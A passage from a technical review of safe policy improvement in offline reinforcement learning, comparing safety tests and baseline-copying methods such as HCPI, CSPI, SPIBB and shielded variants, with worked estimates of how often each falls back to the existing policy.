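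These are favorable conditions for a safety test. The simulated link between prediction and outcome was strong, and the existing classifier was random enough for importance sampling to work. A real bank's lending decisions might explain only a small part of its clients' later finances.

### Refusing to certify a training set

*Certified Safety Curation* (Haroon and Fleming, 2026) applies a safety test to the data a policy will learn to imitate, before the policy exists. The data are logs of simulated robots, and a trajectory is unsafe if its total cost, for things like speeding or entering hazardous areas, is over a budget. A scoring model ranks the trajectories by how safe they look, and a new policy learns to copy the highest-ranked ones.

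To check the selection, someone labels 200 randomly chosen trajectories as safe or unsafe. The method certifies the selection if these labels show, with δ = 0.1, that at most 25% of it is unsafe. Otherwise, it returns a cautious selection marked as uncertified.

The method can test several selections without dividing δ among them. It starts with the top 15% of trajectories and tests larger and larger selections in a fixed order, stopping at the first failure. To certify a bad selection, it must wrongly pass the first bad one in the sequence, which happens with probability at most δ. But if the first test fails, the method refuses, even if a later selection would have passed.

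The probability of a refusal therefore depends only on the first test. About 30 of the 200 labeled trajectories fall in the top 15%, and the selection passes if no more than four of them are unsafe. It passes about 82% of the time if 10% of the selection is truly unsafe, but only about 26% of the time if 20% is, even though 20% is still within the limit. With 50 labels instead of 200, only seven or eight fall in the top 15%, and the evidence is borderline even if all of them are safe.

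The method certified a selection for four of the 15 main tasks and none for the other eleven. With a looser limit of 40% unsafe trajectories, it certified a selection for eight of the nine tasks that Haroon and Fleming tested at that limit. At 10% it almost never certified anything, and at 5% it never did. Certification at 5% was impossible with this many labels because it requires about 45 labeled trajectories in the top group, all of them safe.

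Many of the refusals at 25% occurred instead because, for some tasks, even the safest-looking selection contained too many unsafe trajectories. Haroon and Fleming prove that in this case the probability of certification is at most δ, however many labels the user collects. They measured how far the best available selection was below the limit, and this distance predicted the ranking of certification rates across 14 tasks almost perfectly. The user can also estimate the certification rate from the labels already bought, which helps in deciding whether to buy more.

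On a task with a simulated four-legged robot called Ant, the method issued a certificate in fewer than 1% of 2,000 random draws of the labels, and every one of those certificates was wrong. The error rate was still well within the allowed limit, δ = 10%, because it is measured over all draws. Haroon and Fleming therefore recommend reporting the estimated certification rate alongside each certificate. Dividing δ by that rate gives an upper limit on the probability that a certificate is wrong. If the method certifies 80% of the time, this limit is 12.5%, but if it certifies 10% of the time or less, the limit is 100% and the certificate means little.

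The policies stayed within budget on 12 of the 15 tasks, although only four tasks had certified data, so a refusal did not mean that the resulting policy was unsafe. Mostly safe data can also produce an unsafe policy. On a swimming task, only 14.5% of the selected trajectories were unsafe, but the policy that copied them had an average cost of 59 against a budget of 20.

Haroon and Fleming also tested the finished policies by running them and computing an empirical Bernstein bound on their average cost. Ten of the 15 policies passed this test in every repetition. The test requires running a policy that may be unsafe, which testing on recorded data is meant to avoid.

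## Experiments on policies that make a single decision per person

When a candidate fails on long trajectories, it is hard to tell whether the test was too strict or the importance weights were too noisy. Problems with one decision per person, such as whether to treat a patient, largely remove the noise in the weights, because each weight is a single ratio. If a trial assigned treatment by coin flip, for example, no weight can exceed 2. Fallbacks then depend mainly on the size of the gain, the noise in people's outcomes, the choice of candidate and the test itself.

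### Moving a cutoff

In *CSPI-MT*, Cho, Pop and colleagues (2024) studied threshold policies, which treat everyone whose score is at or above a cutoff. The score, such as a patient's risk or a customer's predicted response to an advertisement, is fixed in advance, so the method only chooses the cutoff. The baseline treats everyone or no one.

The experiments compared HCPI with two new methods. CSPI (calibrated safe policy improvement) tests one cutoff, and CSPI-MT (the same method with multiple testing) can test several. All three methods used 20% of the data to choose candidates and 80% to test them.

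In the first synthetic problem, scores are spread evenly from −2 to 2, and each person's treatment effect equals their score. The baseline treats no one, so treating everyone with a score above zero gains 0.5 per person. In the second, treatment harms the eighth of people with the lowest scores, helps the eighth with the highest and has no effect on the rest. The baseline there treats everyone. Outcomes have a standard deviation of about 19 in both problems, so the gains are small compared with the noise. Cho and colleagues ran 500 simulations at each of ten allowed error rates from 1% to 20%.

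Another experiment used records from a French trial that compared public and private job counseling for 33,797 unemployed people. The outcome was whether a person found work within six months, the score was age, and the baseline gave everyone private counseling. Each simulated dataset contained 25,000 records drawn with replacement from the trial.

At an allowed error rate of 5%, both new methods passed candidates more than twice as often as HCPI's t-test in the two synthetic problems, and about 50% more often on the jobs data. Since no pass rate can exceed 100%, HCPI with the t-test must have fallen back in more than half of the synthetic runs and at least about a third of the jobs runs. At an allowed error rate of 1%, the new methods' average improvement was at least four times HCPI's.

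HCPI with an exact bound never passed a candidate in any of the three problems, although at least half of the available cutoffs were better than the baseline. In the synthetic problems, this version used a form of Hoeffding's inequality that allows for a standard deviation of up to 66 in each person's estimated gain, but the actual standard deviation for the best cutoff is about 26. At a 5% error rate, it subtracts more than the whole gain of 0.5 until the test set has about 104,000 records. On the jobs data, with 20,000 test records, it subtracts almost 10 percentage points from the estimated gain in the re-employment rate.

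These results are a harsh verdict on Hoeffding's inequality, but less so on HCPI, whose original capped bound is usually much tighter.

In a third synthetic problem, treatment made everyone slightly worse off and the baseline treated no one, so keeping the baseline was correct. Choosing the best-looking cutoff without a test was wrong more than 80% of the time, because with many cutoffs to choose from, treatment usually seems to help some group. The methods that used a test all kept their error rates below the allowed level. The sample size for this experiment is 12,000 in the paper's text but 2,000 in a figure caption.

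### Why the new methods pass more often

The new methods measure the candidate's gain over the baseline directly, as *Learning Multi-Agent Orchestration* does, so people whom both policies would treat the same way add no noise to the estimate.

Suppose a trial assigns treatment by coin flip and has a 50% success rate, and a new cutoff changes the treatment of 10% of people. The estimate of the candidate's performance has a variance of about 0.75 per person, while the estimate of its difference from the baseline has a variance of about 0.2. Testing the difference therefore takes a little over a quarter as many records, and it also accounts for uncertainty about the baseline's performance.

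The measured gap does not include this advantage, because Cho and colleagues changed HCPI so that it also tests the difference. The original version would probably have done worse.

The second improvement is the doubly robust estimator, which Zorzi and colleagues also used and which here takes its predictions from a regression model. In the first synthetic problem, two recorded traits account for 93% of the variation in untreated outcomes. If the model is accurate, the standard deviation of the estimated gain for the best cutoff falls from about 26 to 16. Most of the remaining noise comes from differences in how people respond to treatment.

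According to the power formula, the test then needs about 2,700 records to pass the best cutoff half the time. With the same number of records, a test using importance sampling alone would pass it only 25% of the time. The better estimator could therefore explain most of the doubling that Cho and colleagues found, although the ratio depends on the sample size.

This estimator has an advantage on the synthetic problems because the regression model has exactly the right form. On the jobs data, the researchers had to use a more flexible model that learns more slowly, and demographic records probably predict re-employment much less accurately. These differences may explain why the improvement there was smaller.

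The new methods also choose candidates differently. HCPI makes a yes-or-no forecast of whether each policy will pass. CSPI applies the power formula to the training data to estimate each cutoff's probability of passing, then picks the cutoff with the highest product of that probability and the estimated gain. Suppose one cutoff has an estimated gain of 0.06 and a 50% chance of passing, and another has a gain of 0.05 and an 80% chance. HCPI could forecast that both will pass and pick the first, but CSPI would pick the second.

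### Testing several cutoffs together

A choice based on one fifth of the data can easily be wrong. CSPI-MT reduces this risk by testing a short list of cutoffs. It starts with the one most likely to pass, then considers cutoffs with higher estimated gains, in order of how closely their estimates correlate with the first cutoff's. It adds a cutoff only if every cutoff on the list is still predicted to pass the stricter test that a longer list requires.

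Dividing δ among the candidates would make this test stricter than necessary, because estimates for nearby cutoffs tend to be wrong in the same direction. If one cutoff treats the top 40% of people and another the top 50%, the two estimates share most of the relevant records and have a correlation of about 0.9. CSPI-MT simulates 10,000 sets of estimation errors with the correlations found in the data. It then sets the multiplier z so that the largest error in a set, measured in standard errors, exceeds z in only a fraction δ of the simulations.

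For δ = 0.05, the multipliers compare as follows when every pair of estimates has a correlation of 0.9.

| Candidates tested | Dividing δ equally | Joint critical value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.645 | 1.645 |
| 2 | 1.96 | 1.80 |
| 5 | 2.33 | 1.97 |
| 10 | 2.58 | 2.08 |

With ten candidates, giving any one of them a 50% chance of passing takes about 54% more records if δ is divided equally among them than if the joint value is used.

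CSPI-MT had its largest advantage in the second synthetic problem. All cutoffs between −1.5 and 1.5 have the same average gain there, because treatment does not affect people whose scores fall in that range. But each of those people adds noise, so a cutoff of 1.5 needs about seven times as many records to pass as a cutoff of −1.5. Noise in the training data can easily make a high cutoff look best, and a method that tests only that cutoff will usually fall back to the existing policy. Cho and colleagues recommend CSPI-MT when the score is only loosely related to the effect of treatment or when many people do not respond. They describe CSPI as the simpler option that still beats HCPI throughout.

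### Overriding the baseline only where good policies agree

Sawarni and colleagues reduce noise by leaving the baseline in place for people whose best treatment is unclear. Their learner first uses half of the training data to find the policy with the highest estimated reward. It then lists the policies whose estimates are close enough to the highest that one of them might be the best. For each of these, it creates a version that abstains wherever that policy and the top one disagree. It then uses the other half of the training data to choose the version with the highest reward, including a bonus for each abstention.

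A larger bonus leads to more abstentions. The safe version of the method tries bonuses of 0, 0.01, 0.05, 0.10 and 0.20, and replaces each abstention with the baseline's decision. It tests the resulting policies in that order, so the ones that change the most decisions come first, and returns the first policy that passes.

The method divides δ equally among its five tests (the Bonferroni correction), which doubles the number of records needed for a 50% chance of passing. Abstaining can make up for this. If changing treatment would have almost no effect on half of the people whose treatment would change, leaving them on the baseline roughly halves the variance and loses almost none of the gain.

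Sawarni and colleagues compared their method with two versions of HCPI and with welfare maximization, which picks the policy with the highest estimated reward and then tests it once. They used simulated datasets of 200 to 5,000 people and varied the noise and the gap between the baseline and the best policy. The main text reports 100 runs per setting, and the appendix reports 500.

With up to 500 people, welfare maximization did better than the other methods. With 1,000 or more people, the abstention method had the highest improvement rate and the largest average gain among accepted policies. Its error rate did not exceed the allowed 5%. This makes sense because the abstention method has to split its training data and pass a stricter test, which matters most when there are few records.

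The five policies probably overlap a lot, so the Bonferroni correction may be stricter than necessary. If their estimates had correlations of 0.9, a joint critical value like the one CSPI-MT uses would reduce the number of records needed by almost 30%. That might move the crossover below 1,000.

The crossover point will be different in other problems. Treatment effects in these simulations ranged from −2 to 2, while the noise had a standard deviation of at most 1. If half the people in the log were treated, a normal test with importance sampling would need only about 95 records, even at the highest noise level, to give the best policy an even chance of passing against a baseline of treating no one. The same test would need about 7,600 records in the first problem of Cho and colleagues. The simulations also suit abstention because effects close to zero are the most common.

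### Designing a policy to pass the test

Economists and operations researchers have recently studied the same problem, calling it statistically significant policy improvement. In *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2025) study how to choose a policy based on its chance of passing a later significance test. Two of them also wrote *A Hierarchy of Policy Learning Problems*.

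Their main example uses a trial in which a US pharmacy chain sent about 680,000 patients one of 22 text messages encouraging flu vaccination, or no message. The researchers trained a model on 474,667 patients and tested policies on the other 203,429. The model predicted that sending each patient the message with the highest estimated effect would raise the vaccination rate by 20%. On the test data, the estimated increase was 3.5%, which was not statistically significant.

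Because there were 23 options, only about 9,200 of the more than 200,000 test patients had received the option this policy would have chosen. The rest had a weight of zero.

Bastani and colleagues instead look for the policy with the smallest standard error at each level of expected gain. For each patient, these policies assign a probability to every message rather than choosing one. They start from the trial's random assignment and move probability away from the messages that look worst for that patient.

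At first, the gain and the standard error grow in proportion, so the expected z-score (the gain divided by its standard error) stays the same. Once the probability of some message reaches zero for some patient, the standard error grows faster than the gain. From then on, a larger expected gain means a lower chance of passing. The policies most likely to pass therefore avoid bad options rather than pick the best option for everyone.

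In the flu data, one such policy had about the same estimated gain, 3.5%, and was significant at the 95% level, but it chose a definite message for only 47% of patients. Another had half the gain but was significant at the 99% level. It left at least two possible messages for every patient.

Bastani and colleagues identify the two policies by their performance on the trial's only test set. The result therefore shows that some policies on their list passed, but not how often a policy chosen in advance would pass. The baseline was the trial's random mix of messages, which is probably easier to beat than the best single message.

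A simulation of refugee placement, with 9,455 people in the test set, gave similar results. When location made a small difference to each person's job prospects, the policy with the highest predicted gain failed the test, while the new method found policies that passed even at 99% confidence. When location made no difference, none of the new method's policies passed.

Bastani and colleagues also derived a formula that can be used to predict fallbacks. It gives the highest expected z-score that any policy can reach on a given test set. If that score is 1, no policy can pass a 5% test more than about 26% of the time, and the user might do better to collect more data first. However, the formula depends on the true average and variance of each person's outcomes, and estimates from a small training set will tend to make the test look easier to pass than it is.

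An older approach, from *Selecting the Most Effective Nudge* (Banerjee and colleagues, 2025), pools similar treatments so that there are fewer policies to compare. Pooling reduces noise but adds a small bias, and Bastani and colleagues say it only works for small sets of policies.

### Using all the data for the test

*Policy Learning with Confidence* (Chernozhukov, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses the full dataset, with no holdout, to compute a lower bound for every policy. A joint critical value makes all the bounds hold at once with probability of about 95%. The method then picks the policy with the highest bound. If the user measures every policy's gain relative to the baseline, the baseline's own gain is exactly zero, so the method falls back to the baseline whenever no other policy has a bound above zero.

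Whether this beats splitting the data depends on the number of policies and how correlated their estimates are. Testing one candidate on 80% of the data with a multiplier of 1.645 is as demanding as testing it on all the data with a multiplier of 1.84. Two policies whose estimates have a correlation of 0.9 need a joint multiplier of only 1.80, so using all the data is slightly better. Ten such policies need 2.08, so any one of them would need about 28% more data to pass than with a split. However, testing them all avoids the risk of choosing the wrong candidate from a small training set.

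Chernozhukov and colleagues applied the method to spending on US social programs rather than to individual treatments. They measured each program's benefit per dollar of net government cost. Among eight programs for adults, the highest estimate was $1.39 per dollar, but its standard error was $1.11, so its lower bound was −$2.14. Their method put 97% of the budget into Medicaid for single adults, whose estimate was $1.16 with a standard error of only $0.04. The whole allocation had a lower bound of $1.04.

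If a safety test required at least $1 of benefit per dollar, the program with the highest estimate would fail and this allocation would pass. For programs for people aged 25 and under, however, the best available lower bound was $0.76, so the same test would have rejected every allocation, and even a cautious choice would not have prevented a fallback.

### Guarantees that hold only in large samples

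The tests in CSPI, CSPI-MT, the abstention method, and the work of Bastani and Chernozhukov and their colleagues all use a normal approximation, so their limits on the error rate are only approximate at any particular sample size.

In return, they need much less data. In the first problem of Cho and colleagues, Hoeffding's inequality requires about 14 times as many records as a normal test with the same estimator to give the best cutoff a 50% chance of passing.

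It is hard to tell from the theory how large a sample is enough. Chernozhukov and colleagues note that, under suitable conditions, the approximation error in their guarantee is of order (log⁵(pn)/n)^¼ for p policies and n records. With 100 policies, 10,000 records and a constant of 1, this is about 2.7. An error in a probability cannot exceed 1, so the formula is uninformative at that sample size. The real error is probably far smaller, but the evidence for that comes from simulations.

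In the simulations Cho and colleagues used to check the error rate, outcomes were normally distributed and half the people received treatment, so the normal approximation should have worked well. The approximation could be much worse for rare outcomes, such as advertisement clicks, or for a cutoff that changes the treatment of only a few people. The theorem behind CSPI excludes the second case by assuming that the share of people affected does not shrink toward zero.

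More data also cannot fix a log in which the old decisions depended on something nobody recorded. If doctors gave a drug mainly to patients who looked healthier, and the records omit this, the drug will appear to work better than it does. Adding data will then increase the test's statistical confidence in the wrong answer. Cho and colleagues assume that no unrecorded factor of this kind affected the decisions, which is safe in a randomized trial but often not in ordinary records.

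A betting bound, which holds at any sample size, could be a compromise for data with bounded outcomes, such as the jobs records. Neither Cho and colleagues nor Sawarni and colleagues included one in their comparisons, so it is unclear how much of the reported advantage over exact methods would remain against a betting bound.

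## Methods that keep the baseline only where data are thin

A safety test accepts or rejects a whole policy. If a candidate is clearly better in most situations but relies on thin data in a few, the test may reject all of it. The abstention method for one-decision problems avoids this by leaving some people on the baseline. Other methods avoid it for long trajectories by deciding separately for each situation and action whether the log contains enough data to justify a change.

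### Copying the baseline, action by action

*Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) introduced SPIBB, the best known of these methods. SPIBB treats the log as a collection of state-action pairs, each of which is one action taken in one situation, such as a square on a board. The user sets a threshold N. If a pair appears in the log fewer than N times, the new policy takes that action in that state with the same probability as the baseline. SPIBB optimizes the remaining probabilities.

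The method uses the whole log to build a model, without separate steps for choosing a candidate policy and testing it. For each state-action pair, the model records the average reward and how often each next state followed. The method then finds the best policy in that model among those that copy the baseline where data are thin. Laroche and colleagues call this copying "bootstrapping", but it is unrelated to the resampling method of that name in HCPI.

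The table adds visit counts to an example from their paper. The log contains 100 visits to one state, where the baseline chooses among four actions.

| Action | Baseline probability | Visits | Estimated return | New probability, N = 25 | New probability, N = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 10 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.4 | 40 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0.3 | 30 | 3 | 0.7 | 0 |
| D | 0.2 | 20 | 4 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

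With a threshold of 25, actions A and D keep their old probabilities. B and C have enough data, so their combined probability of 0.7 goes to C, which has the higher estimated return. The average estimated return in this state rises from 2.6 to 3.0. With a threshold of 15, only A keeps its old probability, and the average rises to 3.7. But the new policy takes action D 90% of the time based on an estimate from 20 visits.

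A fallback can therefore be partial. At a threshold of 25, half of the pairs stay on the baseline, and they account for 30% of the baseline's decisions in this state. The share of pairs that stay on the baseline can also understate the fallback. At a threshold of 35, only B has enough data, so the method can't shift B's probability to another action, and the policy in this state doesn't change.

Actions that the baseline rarely takes stay on the baseline longest. At a threshold of 25, action A needs about 250 visits to the state, and an action with a probability of 1% needs about 2,500. SPIBB never takes an action that the baseline never takes.

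Laroche and colleagues also tested a variant that may lower the probability of a rarely seen action but not raise it. At a threshold of 25, the variant would move A's probability to C. They have no safety proof for it, but it did better in most of their experiments. A reasonable baseline tends to avoid bad actions, so the actions it rarely takes are often worth dropping.

A fixed threshold treats 24 visits and no visits alike. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2019) replaces it with a budget. Each change in an action's probability uses up budget in proportion to the uncertainty about that action. If uncertainty is one divided by the square root of the visit count, moving a probability of 0.2 from B to D uses 0.076 of the budget. Moving it from B to an action seen only once would use three times as much. The policy can therefore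 change a little even where data are thin.

All these versions need the baseline's probabilities, which may not have been recorded if people made the old decisions. In *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy*, Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019) estimated the probabilities from the log and found that this reduced performance only slightly.

### The visit count behind the guarantee

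Laroche and colleagues start from an earlier theorem about ordinary learning, which copies nothing from the baseline. It requires every pair to appear in the log at least

N = 8V² ln(2SA·2^S/δ) / (ζ²(1 − γ)²)

times. S is the number of states, A is the number of actions and V is the largest possible return. The discount factor γ (gamma) is the amount by which each step of delay multiplies a reward, and ζ (zeta) is the loss the user will tolerate. With this much data, the policy that looks best in the model is at most ζ worse than the baseline, with probability at least 1 − δ.

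The formula gives about 8.2 million visits per state-action pair for a problem with 25 states, 4 actions, a discount factor of 0.95, a maximum return of 1, an allowed loss of 0.1 and a δ of 0.05.

The discount factor and the logarithm make the number so large. A discount factor of 0.95 corresponds to a planning horizon of 1/(1 − 0.95), or 20 steps. Errors in the model can add up over those steps, so each estimate must be 20 times as precise, which takes 400 times as much data. The logarithm contributes another factor of 25.6, mostly from the term 2^S, which allows for the possibility of any action leading to any state.

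SPIBB's own theorem applies the requirement only to state-action pairs where the policy may change, but it needs four times as many visits, about 33 million. Laroche and colleagues suspect that a better proof would remove this factor of four.

The thresholds in the SPIBB experiments were mostly between 5 and 100. One of the test problems is a gridworld with 25 states, 4 actions and the same discount factor. If a trajectory takes about 20 moves, the largest log, with 10,000 trajectories, contains about 200,000 visits spread over 100 state-action pairs, so no pair could come close to the 8.2 million visits that the theorem requires. With that threshold, SPIBB would have returned the baseline unchanged in every run at every dataset size tested.

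SPIBB's theoretical guarantee is too weak to be useful at the thresholds used in the experiments. At a threshold of 20, the theorem allows a loss of about 128, although returns in the gridworld are between 0 and 1. The allowed loss does not fall below 1 until the threshold reaches about 328,000. The evidence that SPIBB is safe at practical thresholds therefore comes only from experiments.

Even with enough data, SPIBB's safety guarantee is weaker than HCPI's, because its theorem allows a loss. The gridworld's baseline scores 0.4, so with an allowed loss of 0.1, a policy that scores 0.3 still counts as a safe improvement. Reducing the allowed loss to 0.01 takes 100 times as much data. The theorem subtracts the improvement measured in the model from the allowed loss, so with 33 million visits per pair and a measured improvement of 0.1, it would rule out any loss.

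The theorem's main advantage is on long trajectories. For a fixed maximum return, doubling the planning horizon quadruples the required visits. With importance sampling, the data requirement can grow exponentially with the horizon, as in the earlier example where the candidate differs from the old policy at every step.

### Learning curves

In the gridworld experiment, an agent crosses a 5×5 board to reach a goal in the opposite corner. It moves in the intended direction 75% of the time and otherwise slips sideways or backward. The best policy scores 0.6 and the baseline scores 0.4. Laroche and colleagues generated 100,000 datasets at each of several sizes, from 10 to 10,000 trajectories. They report each method's average performance and its average over the worst 1% of datasets, which shows how bad the result can be for an unlucky user.

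SPIBB's average score was close to that of the best method, and it was nearly optimal on large datasets. In the worst 1% of datasets, the variant that can drop rarely seen actions stayed above the baseline at every dataset size in the main comparison. The standard version did slightly worse, and fell below the baseline when the threshold was low and the dataset had only 10 trajectories.

Much of this safety on small datasets comes from changing the baseline very little. Ten trajectories contain about 200 moves, so at most 10 of the 100 pairs can have at least 20 visits, and at most 40 can have at least 5. The curves plot performance, not the share of pairs that stayed on the baseline, so they do not directly show how quickly this partial fallback shrinks as the dataset grows.

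Ordinary batch learning, which returns the best policy in the model with no restrictions, beat the baseline on average but stayed well below the optimum. Its average did not rise steadily with more data. In the worst 1% of datasets it did very badly, sometimes even with large logs. The baseline takes some actions so rarely that even a large log may contain them only once or twice. If one of those attempts went well by chance, ordinary learning builds its policy around that action.

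When Laroche and colleagues collected the data with a random policy instead, every action appeared often. Once it had 100 trajectories, ordinary learning beat the baseline even in its worst 1% of datasets. SPIBB still did better overall, but it was not completely safe with 20 or fewer trajectories and a threshold of 10 or less.

HCPI improved on the baseline less than SPIBB did. Compared with ordinary learning, it was more cautious on small datasets and slightly better on large ones. It was nearly safe in the worst 1% of runs. But the main comparison ran HCPI at a δ of 0.9, a confidence level of only 10%, which Laroche and colleagues chose because it gave the best balance of average and worst-case results. At that level, the t-test's lower bound is about 1.28 standard errors above the estimate, so a fixed candidate no better than the baseline would pass about 90% of the time. At 95% confidence,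 users should expect many more fallbacks than these curves suggest.

They also tested two methods that account for errors in the model. One, the robust method, chooses the policy with the best worst-case return over all models consistent with the data. The complete method includes a safety test, which no policy passed with fewer than 50,000 trajectories, so it always returned the baseline in those cases. Without the test, the method did worse than ordinary learning. Its policies kept the agent in the middle of the board, where data were plentiful, and never sent it toward the goal.

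The other method subtracts a penalty from the reward for rarely seen actions. Its safety test also failed every time. Without the test, it matched SPIBB's average only when the penalty coefficient was 0.003. At 0.002 it behaved like ordinary learning, and at 0.004 it avoided the goal. The method's theory required a coefficient of about 100.

In a second experiment, on randomly generated problems, the best method depended on the quality of the baseline, which ranged from nearly random to nearly optimal. With a nearly random baseline, almost any change was an improvement, so ordinary learning did better than SPIBB on small datasets, in both average and worst-case performance. With a nearly optimal baseline, only SPIBB avoided serious losses in the worst 1%.

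SPIBB can also be used when there are too many states to count. In a helicopter simulation, position and speed vary continuously, so no state repeats exactly. Laroche and colleagues counted similar states as partial visits and used a neural network to estimate returns. With 10,000 to 30,000 recorded steps, an unrestricted network did worse than the baseline on average. The SPIBB version beat the baseline on average at any threshold of 1 or more, and in the worst 10% of runs at thresholds of 8 or more. These results come from 20 datasets of each size, with 15 training runs on each.

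### Several requirements at once

*Multi-Objective SPIBB* (Satija, Pineau and colleagues, 2021) gives a more direct comparison with safety tests. The new policy had to be at least as good as the baseline on each of several objectives, such as reaching a goal quickly and staying out of pits.

This multi-objective version of SPIBB uses the budget from Nadjahi and colleagues and adds the condition that, in each state, the new action probabilities must not lower the estimated return for any objective. The baseline meets this condition, so the method always has a policy to output.

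The version based on HCPI mixes an optimized policy with the baseline in ten proportions. It tests each mixture on every objective, dividing δ among the objectives, and returns the best mixture that passes, or the baseline if none does. The safety proof does not account for testing ten mixtures on the same data, so the true error rate could be higher than δ.

Satija and colleagues ran both methods on 100 random 10×10 gridworlds, with 10, 50, 500 or 2,000 trajectories and a δ of 0.1. Both kept average error rates below 10% at every dataset size, and their improvements grew with more data. A learner that maximized a weighted sum of the objectives often did worse than the baseline on at least one of them, however much data it had.

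With a well-chosen budget, the SPIBB version improved more than the test-based version from the same data. But the researchers tuned both methods on a gridworld whose true dynamics they knew, and discarded any setting that broke a requirement there. Someone with only a log cannot check whether a setting meets the requirement. The choice of budget matters because the largest budget in their main comparison led to more errors than a budget one tenth as large.

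In a smaller experiment with 10 gridworlds, both methods tended to return the baseline once there were more than 17 objectives. In the test-based version, a candidate with a 95% chance of passing each of 17 independent tests has only a 42% chance of passing them all. SPIBB's condition also gets harder to meet as objectives are added. If a change has no real effect on 16 objectives, and noise makes each estimated effect equally likely to be positive or negative, the change has a 1 in 65,536 chance of looking harmless on all 16, assuming independent errors. Keeping the baseline state by state therefore does not prevent a complete fallback when there are many objectives.

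The researchers also used hospital records of 20,954 patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The policy chose doses of fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. The two objectives were survival and avoiding treatments that doctors had rarely used for similar patients. The survival score ranges from −100 to 100.

In two of the four settings, the test-based version had a survival score of 65.95, exactly the score that Satija and colleagues report elsewhere for the doctors. Its score for rare treatments was also the same in both settings, so it had probably fallen back to the doctors' policy. The SPIBB version scored 66.1 and 67.7 in those settings, compared with an average of 64.8 for the doctors over ten divisions of the data. In the other two settings, both methods found much larger improvements and had nearly equal scores.

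These scores are estimated from old records rather than measured by treating patients, and high estimates can be misleading. A learner that maximized survival alone scored 97.7, yet it recommended vasopressors in 562 of the 722 states where doctors most often gave none. Two SPIBB policies recommended them in 93 and 134 of those states. The sepsis experiment also treated δ as a tunable setting, so neither method's results there came with a fixed confidence level.

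### Getting more from the same log

*More for Less* (Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues, 2023) reduces the number of visits that the guarantee requires without changing SPIBB itself. The original proof requires estimating the probabilities of all possible next states at once. The new proof replaces each transition with a series of yes-or-no questions: did the action lead to state 1? If not, did it lead to state 2? Estimating the probabilities of two answers takes less data than estimating those of 25, and the term 2^S disappears from the formula. The required number of visits then grows with the logarithm of the number of states instead of the number itself.

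For the problem with 25 states, this lowers SPIBB's requirement from 33 million visits per pair to about 18 million. A second bound, which uses a more exact calculation for yes-or-no outcomes, lowers it to about 13 million. The reduction is greater for larger problems. Wienhöft and colleagues say their simpler bound is ten times lower at around 100 states, but their formulas give a factor of about five at that size and ten at about 250 states. At 100 states, even their better bound requires over 10 million visits per pair, which they call infeasible in practice.

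They therefore tested the practical effect indirectly. They chose a threshold for standard SPIBB, calculated the loss it allows, and found the lower thresholds at which their new bounds allow the same loss. In the gridworld, SPIBB with the lowest threshold began to beat the baseline with about half as much data. Results on two other problems were similar. A user could get the same reduction in data by lowering the threshold without the new bounds. The new proof shows that doing so does not weaken the formal guarantee, but at practical thresholds that guarantee was already too weak to matter.

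Pooling data can save much more. On an icy board, for example, the chance of slipping may be the same on every square, so a slip on one square is evidence about all of them. *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* describes a version of SPIBB that adds up the visits to all state-action pairs known to share the same probabilities. If all 100 pairs in a gridworld shared them, each visit would count toward all 100. In the gridworld and in a 20-round game of rock-paper-scissors, pooling cut the data needed by a factor of more than 100.

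The same paper tests a way to remove actions before looking at any data. If an action's best possible outcome is worse than what another action guarantees, a good policy never needs to take it. Removing such actions reduced the data requirement by up to a factor of 100 in two of the five test problems and had no effect in the other three.

Both savings depend on extra knowledge. For pooling, the user must know which pairs share probabilities, but not their values. Pooling also spreads errors, because one wrong estimate affects many pairs. In three of the five problems, the worst runs fell below the baseline, and the losses were more severe with pooling than without.

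The paper notes that these losses were within the amount the guarantee allows, but in rock-paper-scissors that amount is too large to be reassuring. Each round is worth between −1 and 1 point, so no two policies can differ by more than 40 points over 20 rounds. At a threshold of 200 visits, the guarantee allows a loss of about 41 points. At 1,000 visits it still allows 19, although the worst runs did improve.

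Another approach makes the fallback safer. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen, 2026) adds a shield to SPIBB. The shield blocks actions that could too easily lead to an unsafe state. The user lists the unsafe states, the target states and the possible transitions. The method then uses the log to estimate a range for each transition's probability, and evaluates each action by the worst case within those ranges.

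The shield also changes the baseline. If the old policy sometimes takes a blocked action, the method moves that probability to the allowed actions. Where data are thin, the new policy copies this corrected baseline instead of the old policy. The performance guarantee compares the new policy with the corrected baseline and, as in ordinary SPIBB, allows some loss.

In four test problems, with 1,000 runs for each and thresholds of 3 to 7 visits, the shielded version generally did better on small datasets. The difference was largest in the worst 1% of runs. In a Pac-Man maze with about 118,000 states, the shielded version's worst 1% of runs did better on average than all the unshielded version's runs did on average, at every dataset size. With large datasets, the two versions did about equally well.

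On the smallest datasets, most of this advantage probably comes from the information the user supplied, not from the log. One of the problems is a frozen lake with 64 squares and four actions. If each move can end on any of three squares, the method needs about 480 visits to a state-action pair to estimate its transition probabilities to within 0.1. After three visits, the range still covers every possible probability, so the log has added almost nothing to the list of unsafe squares and possible moves. In some states, no action can then meet the safety limit, and the shield allows the actions that come closest.

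## How much data it takes to match learners with no safety test

Keeping the baseline is safe, but it gives up improvements that a less cautious learner would have made. One way to measure this loss is to compare a safe method with an unconstrained learner, which always returns the policy it estimates to be best. The matching sample size is the dataset size at which the safe method's average performance reaches the unconstrained learner's. Thomas and colleagues say a main drawback of HCPI is that it needs more data than ordinary learning. But their 2015 plots do not show how much more, because they include no unconstrained learner.

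### Sources of the shortfall

A safe method can fall behind an unconstrained learner for three reasons:

- The test rejects some candidates that are truly better than the baseline.
- The search uses only the training part of the log, so it picks weaker candidates than it would with the whole log.
- The constraint may rule out the policies with the highest reward.

The earlier two-candidate example shows how the losses from fallbacks and from a small training set change with the amount of data. One candidate has a gain of 0.05 and the other has none. The safe method uses one fifth of the log to choose between them and the rest for a normal test, while the unconstrained learner uses the whole log to choose and skips the test.

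| Trajectories in the log | Average gain, unconstrained | Lost to the smaller training set | Lost to fallbacks | Average gain, tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.047 | 0.009 | 0.014 | 0.024 |
| 2,000 | 0.050 | 0.004 | under 0.001 | 0.046 |

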